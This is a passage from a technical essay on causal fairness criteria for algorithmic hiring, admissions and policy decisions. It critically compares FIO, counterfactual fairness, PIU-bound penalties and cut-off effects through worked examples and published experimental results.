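That conclusion is hard to believe, because the bounds on total harm are too narrow. They imply average gaps of about 0.34 in one direction and 0.52 in the other. The sum of the two gaps can't exceed the share of the two distributions that doesn't overlap. So among people with the same baseline features, the distress levels of those with and without a voucher offer would overlap by at most about 15%. If half of them had received an offer, one could use the distress score to tell who had with about 93% accuracy. A voucher offer is very unlikely to have such a large effect, so estimation error probably explains much of the result. A simpler estimator put direct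 harm between 12% and 62%. Separating direct from indirect harm also requires assuming that no hidden factor affects both where families live and how distressed they are, which is doubtful when families choose where to move.

### The case for a population target

Yan and colleagues don't regard the harmed fraction as better than an average in general, because the two suit different questions. Some questions about discrimination are about groups. For example, Nabi and Shpitser suggest defining the gender wage gap as the effect of gender on pay along inappropriate pathways. A government that wants to know how much discrimination lowers women's pay needs the average effect and doesn't have to know what any particular woman would have earned as a man.

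A regulator can also show whether an employer meets a standard based on the average effect. If the regulator instead required proof from a firm's past decisions that sex had changed none of them, the records could almost never provide it. This follows from Kallus's result, because even a perfectly fair firm's decisions usually depend partly on things that nobody recorded. The regulator would have to either fail fair and unfair firms alike or accept assumptions about the joint distribution that no data can test.

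This argument doesn't help the woman who fails the strength test and scores 0.2 less than a man who fails. The advantage of women who pass does not compensate her, and the court in *Carson* rejected that kind of offsetting. The effects of +0.2 and −0.3 come directly from the scores and test results that FIO already uses, and are lost only when FIO averages them, so its defenders can't claim that her disadvantage is missing from the data. The joint distribution matters for what remains uncertain, such as whether the PIU is nearer to 0.24 or 0.72.

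An analyst who uses FIO can therefore report the direct effect for each test result and each group of baseline features alongside the average, or constrain the effect within each group. With many small groups, the separate estimates become unreliable. If the true effect is zero in every group but each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the average absolute estimate will still be about 0.08, which could look like hidden discrimination. Constraining every group can also reduce accuracy much more than constraining the average, because for the direct effect it amounts to ignoring the protected attribute.

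## Methods that aim at fairness for each individual

Leaving sex out of the model guarantees fairness to each person only along the direct path. If the path through the number of children is also unfair, the firm can drop that feature too, or make assumptions that let it calculate how many children each applicant would have had as the other sex.

### Counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness, Kusner and colleagues' criterion, requires a person's prediction to be the same as it would have been with a different protected attribute. For a prediction $\hat Y$ and a person with attribute $a$ and features $x$, this means

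$$P(\hat Y(a') = y \mid A = a, x) = P(\hat Y(a) = y \mid A = a, x)$$

for every $y$ and every other value $a'$ of the attribute.

A prediction is counterfactually fair if it depends only on things the attribute does not influence, namely the baseline features and the noise terms in the structural equations. Nobody observes the noise terms, so Kusner and colleagues' algorithm first infers them from each person's features and then trains a predictor on them and the baseline features. Suppose scores on the strength test follow the equation $M = 50 + 16A + \varepsilon_M$. A woman who scores 70 and a man who scores 86 both have a noise term of 20, so a counterfactually fair model gives them the same prediction if they are otherwise alike.

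The firm then loses the 16 points of strength that men have on average, even if the job requires strength. Chiappa and Gillam (2018) object to the criterion for this reason in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*. In the Berkeley admissions case, the criterion would count the effect of sex through choice of department as unfair, but they think that effect is acceptable.

### Correcting features along unfair pathways

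Path-specific counterfactual fairness requires a person's prediction to be the same as it would have been if their protected attribute had been different along the unfair pathways only. The method fits the structural equations and infers each person's noise terms. It then recalculates the features on unfair pathways with the attribute at its baseline value, and predicts the outcome from the corrected features.

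In the additive example from earlier, being a man adds 4 points directly and lowers the number of children by 0.5. Each child takes 2 points off the score and 1 point off the test result, and each point on the test is worth half a point. Leaving out constants, a man with one child and a test result of 80 scores

$$4 - 2 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 80 = 42$$

With women as the baseline group, his corrected number of children is 1.5. The extra half child lowers his test result to 79.5, so his fair score is

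$$0 - 2 \times 1.5 + 0.5 \times 79.5 = 36.75$$

The correction removes 5.25 points from the man's score, which is the whole unfair effect in that example. He keeps the 8 points that men gain through strength alone, and women's scores don't change. His own test result and family still affect his score, whereas the original version of FIO would average over them. Chiappa and Gillam regard that averaging as one of FIO's main weaknesses.

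The correction works only if the equations are right. In one simulation, the true equation for a feature contained a nonlinear term that the fitted linear model left out. The inferred noise therefore included the missing term and depended on the protected attribute, so the "corrected" feature still carried unfair influence.

To deal with this, they replace the linear equations with neural networks and give each feature that needs correcting its own hidden variable. A second network estimates the hidden variables from a person's recorded features. During training, a penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are, keeps the hidden variables' distributions similar for men and women. For a new person, the method draws several values of the hidden variables, computes a fair prediction from each and averages them.

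The first test used data on 4,526 Berkeley applicants, altered so that sex also affected admission directly. A model that used only the department was right 67.9% of the time, compared with 71.6% for one that also used sex and 67.1% for the corrected model. The test set had 1,026 people, so the 0.8-point gap between the corrected model and the department-only model could be chance. But leaving out sex would have been enough to remove this direct effect, so the experiment mainly shows that little information is lost by using the hidden variables.

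The Adult census data are a harder test because paths through marital status also count as unfair. Across four settings, the accuracy of the corrected predictions ranged from 74.0% to 81.7%. In the most accurate setting, the hidden variable for marital status still depended strongly on sex. In another setting, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures this dependence, was about 200 times smaller. Accuracy there was 79.4%, compared with 76% for predicting a low income for everyone. The least accurate setting did worse than that rule and did not reduce the MMD further.

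In *The Fairness Hierarchy*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues take a similar approach. They generate counterfactual predictions from a structural model and block the attribute's influence along chosen paths, without constraining how the model is fitted. They learn the causal graph from data, so errors in the graph also carry over into each person's counterfactual.

### When the noise is not additive

An additive-noise model assumes that each feature equals some function of its causes plus a noise term. Switching the attribute then moves the feature by the same amount for everyone with the same other causes. Suppose instead that past employers gave men twice as much work as women, so that an applicant's years of experience are

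$$D = (1 + A)\, U$$

where $U$ is spread evenly between 0 and 4. Women have 2 years of experience on average and men have 4, so an additive model concludes that being a man adds 2 years:

| Applicant | Recorded experience | True value as the other sex | Additive model's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Woman | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Man | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Man | 7 | 3.5 | 5 |

If the pathway through experience is unfair and women are the baseline group, the man with 7 years of experience keeps 1.5 years of unfair advantage, while the man with 1 year is assigned a negative number of years. The errors average zero among men and among women, but the method is wrong for almost every individual. FIO has been criticized for the same reason.

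An analyst could notice this mistake, because the residuals range from −2 to 2 for women and from −4 to 4 for men. Taking logarithms would fix it by making the equation additive. A neural network with a hidden variable could also learn the multiplicative equation, so Chikahara and colleagues aren't quite right to describe Chiappa and Gillam's method as limited to additive noise.

More flexible equations do not solve the underlying problem, however. Suppose experience is $U$ for women and $8 - 2U$ for men. The data look the same as before and $U$ is still independent of sex, but a woman with 3 years of experience would now have had 2 years as a man instead of 6. The hidden variable has the same distribution for both sexes in both cases, so choosing between them requires a further assumption, for example that the most experienced women would also have been among the most experienced men.

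### What the data alone can guarantee

The bounds from Wu, Zhang and colleagues require no assumption about the form of the equations. If the range for people with identical features lies within the firm's tolerance, the firm has shown that its model is fair to that group on average. If the range excludes zero, the model is unfair to the group. The range found earlier for men who passed the strength test, −0.09 to 0.13, supports neither conclusion.

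One can ask what a model would have to look like to be fair to every person in every case compatible with the data. Let $D$ now be 1 for applicants with children and 0 for the rest, and suppose that both values occur among men and among women. No data can rule out that $D(0)$ and $D(1)$ are independent. All four combinations then occur, including women with children who would have had none as men and women without children who would have had some. Write $h(a, d)$ for the score at a given level of strength. Fairness to each of these people requires

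$$h(0,0) = h(1,0), \quad h(0,0) = h(1,1), \quad h(0,1) = h(1,0), \quad h(0,1) = h(1,1)$$

All four scores must therefore be the same, so the model has to ignore both sex and the number of children. A firm that wants to use the number of children and still guarantee fairness to each person has to assume something about how $D(0)$ and $D(1)$ are related.

### The penalty on individual unfairness

Chikahara and colleagues aim for individual fairness without such an assumption. They want to bring the PIU, the share of people whose decision the unfair switch would change, close to zero by limiting it from above. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ again the shares of people who would get a positive decision before and after the switch, their theorem is

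$$\text{PIU} \le 2\,\{\alpha(1 - \beta) + \beta(1 - \alpha)\}$$

The expression in braces is what the PIU would be if the two decisions were independent. So the true PIU is at most twice that value, however the decisions are related.

The proof is short. Swapping the two situations, or swapping acceptance with rejection, leaves both sides unchanged, so it is enough to consider $\alpha \le \beta \le 1 - \alpha$. In that case, the upper bound on the PIU derived earlier is $\alpha + \beta$. It remains to show that

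$$\alpha + \beta \le 2\alpha + 2\beta - 4\alpha\beta, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad 4\alpha\beta \le \alpha + \beta$$

This holds because $4\alpha\beta = (\alpha + \beta)^2 - (\alpha - \beta)^2 \le (\alpha + \beta)^2$, and $(\alpha + \beta)^2 \le \alpha + \beta$ when $\alpha + \beta \le 1$.

The factor of 2 cannot be smaller. In the firm with two prejudiced managers, $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ and every decision would change, so the PIU is 1, twice its value of 0.5 under independence. A more general theorem by Rubinstein and Singla would give a factor of 200.

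The method trains a classifier to minimise its average prediction error plus $\lambda G$, where

$$G = \hat\alpha(1 - \hat\beta) + \hat\beta(1 - \hat\alpha)$$

and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The estimates $\hat\alpha$ and $\hat\beta$ are weighted averages of the classifier's own outputs. To compute $\hat\beta$ for the construction firm, one has to reweight the men so that their strength matches that of women with the same number of children and baseline features. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio needed for this is

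$$\frac{p(m \mid 0, d, c)}{p(m \mid 1, d, c)} = \frac{p(0 \mid d, m, c)}{p(1 \mid d, m, c)} \cdot \frac{p(1 \mid d, c)}{p(0 \mid d, c)}$$

The firm therefore only has to model the probability that an applicant is male or female, which is easier than modelling the distribution of strength. The method makes the same assumptions as FIO, and the classifier can use every feature.

### The experiments

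The 2021 paper compares this penalty with four alternatives on synthetic hiring data, the German credit data and the Adult data. The German data contain 1,000 loan applicants, and the task is to predict who is a good credit risk. In Chikahara, *Causal Inference for Scientific Discoveries and Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, a later doctoral thesis, the same experiments appear with 20 repetitions each. These are the average accuracies with a small neural network, together with the accuracy of always predicting the more common class:

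| Method | Synthetic | German | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 88.0% | 77.1% | 83.2% |
| Penalty on the mean effect ("FIO") | 84.5% | 71.9% | 80.3% |
| Penalty on the PIU bound | 80.1% | 74.0% | 75.4% |
| Path-specific counterfactual fairness | 75.3% | 75.1% | 74.2% |
| Features on unfair pathways dropped | 76.6% | 71.1% | 74.8% |
| Always the more common class | 53% | 70% | 75% |

The Adult figures in the 2021 paper are similar, with 75.2% for the new method, 81.2% for FIO and 83.2% without a constraint.

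The method called FIO in these experiments differs from Nabi and Shpitser's original. It penalises the mean effect of a classifier that uses all the features, and it omits the step of averaging over features when predicting for new people. This probably explains much of why its accuracy on the Adult data is 80.3%, compared with 72% for the original.

Chikahara and colleagues measured unfairness in four ways: the mean unfair effect, the variation in the effect between groups of people with identical features, the upper bound on the PIU, and the PIU itself. They could calculate the variation and the PIU itself only for the synthetic data, because these require the true structural equations. They report that all the measures they could calculate were close to zero with the new penalty, but only the mean effect was close to zero with the FIO penalty.

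On the synthetic data, penalising the bound gave a PIU of about 0.06 and an accuracy of 80.1%. Penalising the true PIU instead lowered the PIU to 0.03, with an accuracy of 79.2%. This is the best evidence in favour of the bound, since it suggests that using it did not reduce accuracy in this simulation.

The comparison with path-specific counterfactual fairness is less convincing. The researchers attribute that method's poor results on the synthetic data to multiplicative noise. In their equation, the number of children is

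$$D = A + \lfloor 0.5\, Q\, U_D \rfloor$$

where $Q$ stands for qualifications, $U_D$ is noise and the brackets mean rounding down. The noise multiplies the qualifications, but sex is simply added, so switching sex changes the number of children by exactly one for everybody. An additive model gets this right. The poor results must have another cause, perhaps the way the neural networks were trained.

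They also measured unfairness differently for that method, comparing its predictions with those it would make if it knew the true equations. This measures errors in the fitted equations. For the other classifiers, they compared predictions before and after switching sex along the unfair pathways. On a second synthetic dataset, with truly additive noise, the two methods did equally well, with accuracies of 72.3% and 72.5%.

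### What a small bound requires

Chikahara and colleagues are right that a bound of zero guarantees that no decision would change. But keeping the bound small restricts the classifier. If $\alpha = \beta = p$, the bound is $4p(1 - p)$, which is below 0.2 only if $p$ is less than 5.3% or more than 94.7%.

If a firm hires exactly the applicants who pass the strength test, and 40% of women pass, then sex has no direct effect on anyone. The PIU is therefore zero, but the bound is $4 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.96$. The earlier upper bound is 0.8, which is tighter but hardly more useful.

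One of the paper's baselines, which drops the features on unfair pathways, has the same problem. Its reported values are zero on all four measures of unfairness. According to the theorem's formula, the bound can be zero for this baseline only if it makes the same prediction for practically everyone in both hypothetical situations.

The reason becomes clearer if one rewrites the penalty as

$$G = (\alpha - \beta)^2 + \alpha(1 - \alpha) + \beta(1 - \beta)$$

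The first term is the square of the mean effect that FIO removes. The other two terms are the variances of the decisions in the two situations, which are zero only if everyone gets the same decision. In the hiring example, with $\alpha = 0.36$ and $\beta = 0.52$, $G$ is about 0.506, and the unfair effect accounts for 0.026 of it. Removing that effect with the closed-form correction lowers $G$ to about 0.489. Halving everyone's score lowers it to 0.346, although men who fail the test are still twice as likely to be hired as women who fail. Rejecting more people therefore lowers the penalty far more than treating them equally does, although prediction error limits how far training goes in this direction.

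Chikahara correctly replies, in effect, that the predictions don't have to become constant, because the penalty acts most strongly on people with large weights. The rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe two hypothetical populations, and the firm's actual hiring rate can be very different. Suppose 5% of women and 70% of men pass the strength test, and the firm hires exactly those who pass. Then $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$ and the bound is 0.19, even though the firm hires most of the men. If 40% of women passed, the same rule would have a bound of 0.96. A firm can therefore get a good certificate because it hires very few women.

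This may have happened in the synthetic experiment. Sex is assigned at random in that experiment, so $\alpha$ is the rate at which the classifier accepts women. If the bound is below 0.2, the classifier must accept fewer than 10% of women or more than 90%. Under the published equations, roughly a quarter of women have a positive outcome. The paper gives only accuracies and measures of unfairness, not the acceptance rates for men and women that would show whether the penalty achieved fairness by rejecting nearly all the women.

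On the Adult data, the method's accuracy of 75.4% is practically the same as the 75% from predicting a low income for everybody, a rule whose PIU and bound are both zero. In the 2021 paper, a logistic regression with the new penalty had an error rate of 24.8% (confidence interval 24.1% to 25.5%), so its advantage over the rule could also be due to chance. Chikahara and colleagues describe their method as individually fair "at a slight cost of prediction accuracy", but here it loses nearly all the accuracy that an ordinary model gains over the rule.

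The predictions still retain some information about income. The thesis reports the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person with a high income gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person with a low one. The AUC was 0.62 for the new penalty, 0.70 for the FIO penalty and 0.80 without a constraint, compared with 0.5 for a rule that treats everyone alike. Dropping the features on unfair pathways gave an AUC of 0.60 and guarantees that the unfair effect is zero for everyone, so the new penalty has only a small advantage over this much simpler method on these data.

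Calculating the bounds separately for different groups, as Yan and colleagues do, solves the problem in some cases. For the firm that hires everyone who passes, the two groups can be the people who would pass if they were women and those who would fail. Everyone in the first group gets the job in both situations and nobody in the second gets it in either, so the bound is zero in each group and the firm's rule is correctly certified as fair.

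A penalty based on these separate bounds would push a classifier towards clear decisions that don't depend on sex, instead of towards rejecting everybody. The penalty works well for the direct arrow, because the unfair switch doesn't change the test result. For the route through the number of children, one could still group people by age or other baseline features, but the relation between $D(0)$ and $D(1)$ would remain unknown and the bound would usually stay loose.

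### Hidden causes and uncertain graphs

Two extensions relax the assumptions. When a hidden common cause prevents the analyst from estimating $\alpha$ and $\beta$, Chikahara and colleagues replace them in the penalty with the least favourable values that the data allow:

$$G = u_\beta(1 - l_\alpha) + u_\alpha(1 - l_\beta)$$

Here $l$ and $u$ are lower and upper bounds, taken from Miles and colleagues' work for the case of a single mediator with discrete values. In a simulation with a hidden cause, this version made fairer predictions than the original penalty but was less accurate (85.1% versus 86.0%).

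The simulation doesn't show that the extension is needed. The only unfair pathway was the direct arrow, and the classifier did not receive the hidden variable. Changing sex to male in the women's records and running the classifier again would therefore have given $\beta$ exactly. Leaving sex out of the model removes the unfair effect completely, and the model without it had an accuracy of 83.8%.

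The second extension, which Chikahara adds in the thesis, is for analysts who are unsure about the causal graph. They supply several candidate graphs, and the method averages the penalty over them. No penalty can be negative, so if the average over five graphs is 0.02 and the true graph is among them, its penalty is at most 0.1.

Chikahara tested this on 5,278 defendants from the COMPAS data, treating as unfair both the direct effect of race on predicted reoffending and its effect through the COMPAS score. The penalised classifier's accuracy was 63.4% with all five graphs, 63.1% with only the graph that the thesis treats as true, and between 61.2% and 62.5% with each of the other four. An unconstrained model reached 67.6%, and always predicting the more common outcome would have given 53%.

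The penalty lowered the bound on the PIU from 0.89 to between about 0.20 and 0.26. But with a bound this low, in each hypothetical population the classifier makes the same prediction for at least 87% of people, although 47% of the defendants reoffended.

### Guarantees and assumptions

All the methods below need a causal graph that is correct, at least for the pathways in question. The third column lists their other assumptions.

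| Method | Guarantee if the assumptions hold | Further assumptions | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIO | The unfair effect averages zero over the population | Those that identify the average effect | Gains and losses can cancel |
| Counterfactual fairness | Each person's prediction would be the same with a different attribute | Correct structural equations, including each person's noise terms | Removes legitimate influence too |
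| Path-specific counterfactual fairness | The same, but only for changes along unfair pathways | Correct structural equations for the features to be corrected | Wrong equations leave errors that can cancel on average |
| Bounds on conditional effects | The average effect among people with identical features lies in a known range | None about the form of the equations | The range is often too wide to decide, and the method does not train a model |
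| Penalty on the PIU bound | The share of people whose decision would change is no larger than the bound | The same as for FIO | A small bound requires nearly uniform decisions in two hypothetical populations |
| Dropping the attribute and all features on unfair pathways | No unfair effect on anyone | None | Loses any legitimate information in those features |

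## When scores become decisions

The firm eventually has to turn each score into a yes or a no, usually by hiring everyone above a cut-off. A constraint on the scores need not survive this step. The closed-form correction gave women a fair score of 0.266 if they fail the strength test and 0.666 if they pass, and gave men 0.268 and 0.662. The direct effect on these scores averages zero, but the direct effect on decisions depends on the cut-off:

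| Cut-off | Whom the firm hires | Direct effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.267 | everyone except women who fail | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = +0.60 |
| 0.5 | everyone who passes | 0 |
| 0.664 | only women who pass | 0.6 × 0 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.40 |

The correction leaves score differences of 0.002 and 0.004 between men and women with the same test result. If a cut-off falls between two such scores, one person gets the job and the other is rejected, even though their scores are nearly equal.

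A person with a score of 0.666 gets the job at 66.6% of the possible cut-offs from 0 to 1. The direct effect on scores is therefore the average of the direct effects on decisions over all possible cut-offs. Here the effect is +0.60 over a very narrow range of cut-offs and −0.40 over a slightly wider one, so they cancel. But the firm uses only one cut-off, where the effect may not be zero. The constraint would still hold for decisions if the firm hired by lottery, giving each applicant a probability of being hired equal to their score.

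The problem arises from constraining only the average effect. If switching the protected attribute along the unfair pathways changes nobody's score, it can't move anyone across a cut-off. In the model that ignores sex and gives everyone a score of 0.27 or 0.66, sex therefore has no direct effect on decisions at any cut-off.

A firm that prefers an average constraint can apply it to the decisions themselves. Let $d(a, m)$ be the probability that the firm hires someone of sex $a$ with test result $m$. The constraint is then

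$$0.6\,\{d(1, \text{fail}) - d(0, \text{fail})\} + 0.4\,\{d(1, \text{pass}) - d(0, \text{pass})\} = 0$$

and the firm looks for the best hiring rule that meets it. Suppose it has room for a fifth of the applicants, as with the cut-off of 0.664. Since 55% of applicants pass, the rule with the highest average score among those hired is to draw lots among them, giving men and women the same 36% chance.

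### What the cut-off adds to a disparity

*Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) starts from a company that used to hire 49% of women and 51% of men. If nothing else distinguishes the applicants, the most accurate yes-or-no prediction is "no" for every woman and "yes" for every man, which widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

To separate the two sources of this gap, they define the margin complement, which is the decision minus the score:

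$$R = \mathbf{1}\{S \ge t\} - S$$

Here $S$ is the score, $t$ is the cut-off, and the first term is 1 for people who reach it and 0 for the rest. The decision is $S + R$. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, any effect on the decision is the effect on the score plus the effect on the margin complement. This holds separately for the direct effect, the indirect effect and the spurious difference that comes from shared causes. For the construction firm with a cut-off of 0.664, the direct effect on the score is zero, so the entire direct effect on the decision, −0.40, comes from the margin complement.

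Plečko and Bareinboim also prove that, under their causal assumptions, the attribute affects the best possible score exactly as it affects the recorded outcome. Their method therefore divides a disparity in decisions into a part that comes from the recorded outcomes and a part that the cut-off adds.

An example in "Fair inference on outcomes" needs correcting. The score is $0.1 + \alpha a + \beta w$, where $w$ is 1 for applicants with a PhD and 0 for the rest, and the paper concludes that a cut-off of 0.5 always raises the direct effect from $\alpha$ to $\alpha/\beta$. But with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, women ($a = 0$) score 0.1 or 0.6 and men ($a = 1$) score 0.2 or 0.7. The cut-off then accepts exactly the applicants with a PhD, so the direct effect falls from 0.1 to zero. The published formula fits a qualification measured on a continuous scale, for which the direct effect would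 double to 0.2. A cut-off can therefore remove or magnify a disparity, depending on how many people score close to the cut-off.

A pathway can count as fair under business necessity, the legal doctrine that lets an employer use a feature related to a protected attribute if the job requires it. Plečko and Bareinboim distinguish two versions. Under weak business necessity, the score may reflect the attribute's effect along the pathway to the extent that the recorded outcome does, but the cut-off must not add to that effect. Strong business necessity allows the cut-off to add any amount.

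The distinction matters even for a simple rule. If the construction firm hires everyone who passes the test, the effect of sex through the test is 0.30 on decisions but about 0.12 on the fair scores, so weak necessity would forbid the rule. Because the test has only two results, the firm could comply only by using a lottery in which passing raised a man's chance of a job by about 39 percentage points instead of 100. That would be strange if the job really requires strength, so strong necessity seems the better reading here. Weak necessity makes more sense when the score is a rough prediction and people just above and below the cut-off hardly differ.

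Plečko and Bareinboim analysed the COMPAS data with a cut-off of 50% and found no statistically significant direct effect of race on reoffending, but a significant direct effect on the predictions. The cut-off contributed noticeably to the disparity along every pathway, and a small minority of defendants accounted for most of the direct part. Nabi and Shpitser had found an odds ratio of 1.3 for reoffending, but they used fewer mediators and compared different groups. Using the MIMIC-IV hospital data, Plečko and Bareinboim imagined a hospital that keeps the half of its patients with the highest predicted risk in its most acute unit. Being Black directly lowered a patient's chance of staying there, and the cut-off added to this effect. The indirect and spurious differences were in the opposite direction.

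### Learning a fair policy

A decision's consequences can also be unfair. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019) extends FIO to this case. Its main example is a child-abuse hotline whose staff decide after each call whether to send a caseworker. The family's race should not directly affect that decision. It also should not affect, either directly or through the caseworker's visit, whether the authorities later separate the child from the family. Race is allowed to affect both the decision and the separation through features that really predict abuse.

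Write $T$ for the decision, $M$ for the legitimate mediators and $Y$ for the utility, a number that sums up how good the outcome is. The method constrains two effects:

$$\mathbb{E}[T(1, M(0))] - \mathbb{E}[T(0)]$$

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1, T(1, M(0)), M(0))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0)]$$

With several decisions in a row, there is one constraint for each decision and one for the final outcome.

The analyst first estimates these effects by inverse probability weighting and constrains only the attribute and mediator models. The analyst leaves the decision model unconstrained because the aim is to find a better policy, and the outcome model because the agency doesn't control how families respond.

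The next step is to find the policy with the highest average utility. One method, Q-learning, fits a regression that predicts the utility of each possible decision from everything known at the time, then picks the decision with the highest prediction. If several decisions are made in sequence, it starts with the last and works backwards. Another method, value search, estimates the average utility of every policy in a limited class and picks the best.

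As in the original version of FIO, the policy can't use new callers' actual values of the constrained features, here race and the mediators. It either averages over them or replaces them with random draws from the constrained models.

Nabi and colleagues state a strong guarantee: both effects will be zero for new people under any policy and any outcome mechanism. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it calculates the effects with the decisions and outcomes in the old data, and a new policy changes both. Their own simulation with a single decision is a counterexample. According to its published equation, switching the attribute directly adds

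$$1 - 3C_2 + M + T$$

to the outcome, where $C_2$ is a baseline feature that averages zero and $M$ and $T$ are each 0 or 1. Under any policy that uses only baseline features, the average direct effect on the outcome is therefore at least 1. The constraint was supposed to keep it between −0.1 and 0.1.

The guarantee does hold for a single decision, for a simpler reason. If a policy ignores a person's race and mediators, changing them doesn't change the decision, so race cannot affect the decision along any pathway, fair or unfair.

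The simulations compare the average utility of the policies with that of the decisions in the old data:

| Simulation | Method | Old decisions | Best policy | Best "fair" policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two decisions | Q-learning | 4.82 | 7.22 | 6.10 |
| Two decisions | Value search | 4.82 | 7.62 | 6.27 |
| One decision | Q-learning | 0.24 | 1.41 | 1.19 |
| One decision | Value search | 0.24 | 1.13 | 1.06 |

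The constrained policies kept at least four fifths of the improvement with one decision and just over half with two. These figures measure how much improvement is lost by using the procedure, not how much would be lost by making outcomes fair, because the effect on the outcome remains.

Nabi and colleagues also applied Q-learning to 5,278 defendants in the COMPAS data. They treated a score of at least 7 out of 10 as a decision to jail the defendant before trial, which covered 28.9% of them. The data contain no measure of utility, so they invented one. Jailing someone counts as −1, releasing someone who doesn't reoffend as +1, and releasing someone who does as $-\theta$. If $p$ is the risk of reoffending, jail has the higher utility when

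$$-1 > (1 - p) - \theta p, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{2}{1 + \theta}$$

At $\theta = 2$ the unconstrained policy jails people whose risk is above 67%, and at $\theta = 3$ those above 50%. Both the fair and the unconstrained policy jailed fewer people than the old decisions did when $\theta$ was between these values, and more when it was above 3. For most values of $\theta$, the fair policy narrowed the racial gap in jail rates without closing it. The researchers suggest that constraining the effect of race through prior convictions would narrow it further. But if the policy already ignores race and convictions, as the method prescribes, the remaining gap must come from differences in age and gender.

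They call the choice of utility function "not innocuous". In this experiment, the policy jails either almost no one or more people than before, depending on one number that can't be determined from the data.

Recent work on medical decisions relaxes some of the causal assumptions. In *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes*, Dolmatov, Moodie and colleagues (2026) choose a treatment for each patient according to its effect along selected pathways. An analyst might want the drug that works best when patients take it as reliably as they would take a reference drug. The method uses interventional effects, which don't require cross-world independence. It also estimates effects for patients with given features, which are more useful for a decision rule than a population average. However, leaving out the pathway through one mediator requires assuming that the effect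 along the other pathways doesn't depend on that mediator's value under the reference treatment. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is strong and best suited to a mediator that is only weakly related to the others. Their pathways start at the treatment rather than at a protected attribute, so using the method for fairness would take further work.

### Policies that every decision maker would reject

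A more basic objection is that causal constraints can make decisions worse for everyone, including the people they are meant to protect. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, develop this argument for a college that can admit a limited share of its applicants. Each decision maker values an applicant with features $x$ at

$$u(x) = P(\text{graduates if admitted} \mid x) + \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{belongs to the target group}\}$$

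where the target group is one that the college wants to admit more of. Decision makers can disagree about $\lambda$, the value of diversity, as long as it isn't negative. A policy is Pareto dominated if there is another affordable policy that none of them likes less and at least one likes more. It is strongly dominated if all of them prefer the alternative.

In the simulated example, a third of the applicants belong to the target group and the college has room for half of all applicants. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both applicants' preparation and their scores on an admissions test. The path from race through opportunities directly to the test score counts as unfair, since it may reflect test coaching rather than preparation. The college sees only race and the test score.

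If the average unfair effect must be zero among applicants with the same race and score, the college has to admit everyone with probability one half. Consider applicants with the race and score that give the highest chance of admission. Fairness requires their chance to equal the average chance of the applicants they might have been in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so everyone in the other group must also have this highest chance, provided that every test score is possible in the counterfactual world. The same argument, starting from the other group, shows that the rest of the first group must have it too. This resembles the earlier result that a firm must ignore the number of children unless it makes further assumptions.

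Compared with this lottery, admitting the half of each group with the highest test scores would keep the same diversity and produce more graduates. Giving a few more places to the target group would then improve on the lottery in both respects. But the conclusion depends on counterfactual scores being unpredictable. If race changed everyone's score by the same number of points, the college could satisfy the constraint by setting cut-offs that differ by that number.

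Their main theorem covers weaker constraints too, and the argument has three steps:

1. A policy that isn't dominated must use a cut-off in each group and fill all the useful places. Otherwise the college could swap a weaker applicant for a stronger one from the same group, and every decision maker would approve.
2. Suppose the unfair effect must be zero separately for younger and older applicants. The condition for younger applicants ties the two groups' cut-offs together, and the number of places then fixes both. At most one candidate policy is left.
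3. That policy would also have to satisfy the condition for older applicants, which it could do only by coincidence. A slight change in the distribution of applicants would break it.

Nilforoshan and colleagues conclude that for "almost every" distribution, any policy that meets the constraints is strongly dominated. The exceptions are negligible, like the chance of a dart hitting one exact point.

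### Whether the theorem applies to FIO

The theorem on path-specific effects doesn't cover FIO, because it assumes separate constraints for at least two kinds of people, while FIO constrains a single average over the whole population. With two groups, the college can choose two cut-offs. The number of places and FIO's constraint can together determine both cut-offs, which then have no other condition to meet.

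Nilforoshan and colleagues nevertheless write that policies of the kind Nabi and Shpitser propose are "typically still Pareto dominated". This may be true under their own definition, which imposes a condition on each group because it uses each person's actual group as the baseline. But it doesn't follow for FIO, which uses one baseline for everyone.

Their admissions example shows the difference. With the target group as the baseline, the college could admit everyone in that group and fill the remaining places with the best of the other applicants. The unfair effect is zero, because members of the target group get in whatever their test scores. No policy dominates this one, because a decision maker with $\lambda$ above 1 likes it best. With the other group as the baseline, a policy with cut-offs could meet the constraint only by admitting all of that group, for whom there isn't room, or practically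 none of it, which would leave places empty. Every policy that meets the constraint is then dominated. Few people would choose either policy, so escaping the theorem doesn't in itself make a policy desirable.

The theorem also leaves out an important simple case. Suppose the direct arrow is the only unfair pathway and the college uses one test score. A single cut-off for both groups then removes the direct effect for every applicant. If a given score also predicts graduation equally well in both groups, this policy produces the most graduates, so it isn't dominated. The theorem assumes that an applicant's actual and counterfactual utilities are not exactly tied, but here they are, because switching the recorded group leaves the test score unchanged.

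Where unfair pathways run through mediators, the theorem is a more serious problem for the stricter versions of FIO. Constraining the effect separately in each age group would give individuals more protection, but the theorem covers that kind of requirement too. Allowing a tolerance helps, because the last step of the proof relies on the effect being required to be exactly zero. A policy that only has to keep the effect within bounds can still meet the requirement after small changes in the distribution.

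### What decision makers value

The theorem also depends on assumptions about the decision makers' preferences. They must agree on how to rank applicants within each group and on which applicants are worth admitting. They value graduation and diversity, but none of them objects to a decision because of how race influenced it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that someone would prefer the dominating policy if they think it wrong to reject an applicant because of an unfair pathway, even when doing so produces more graduates and more diversity.

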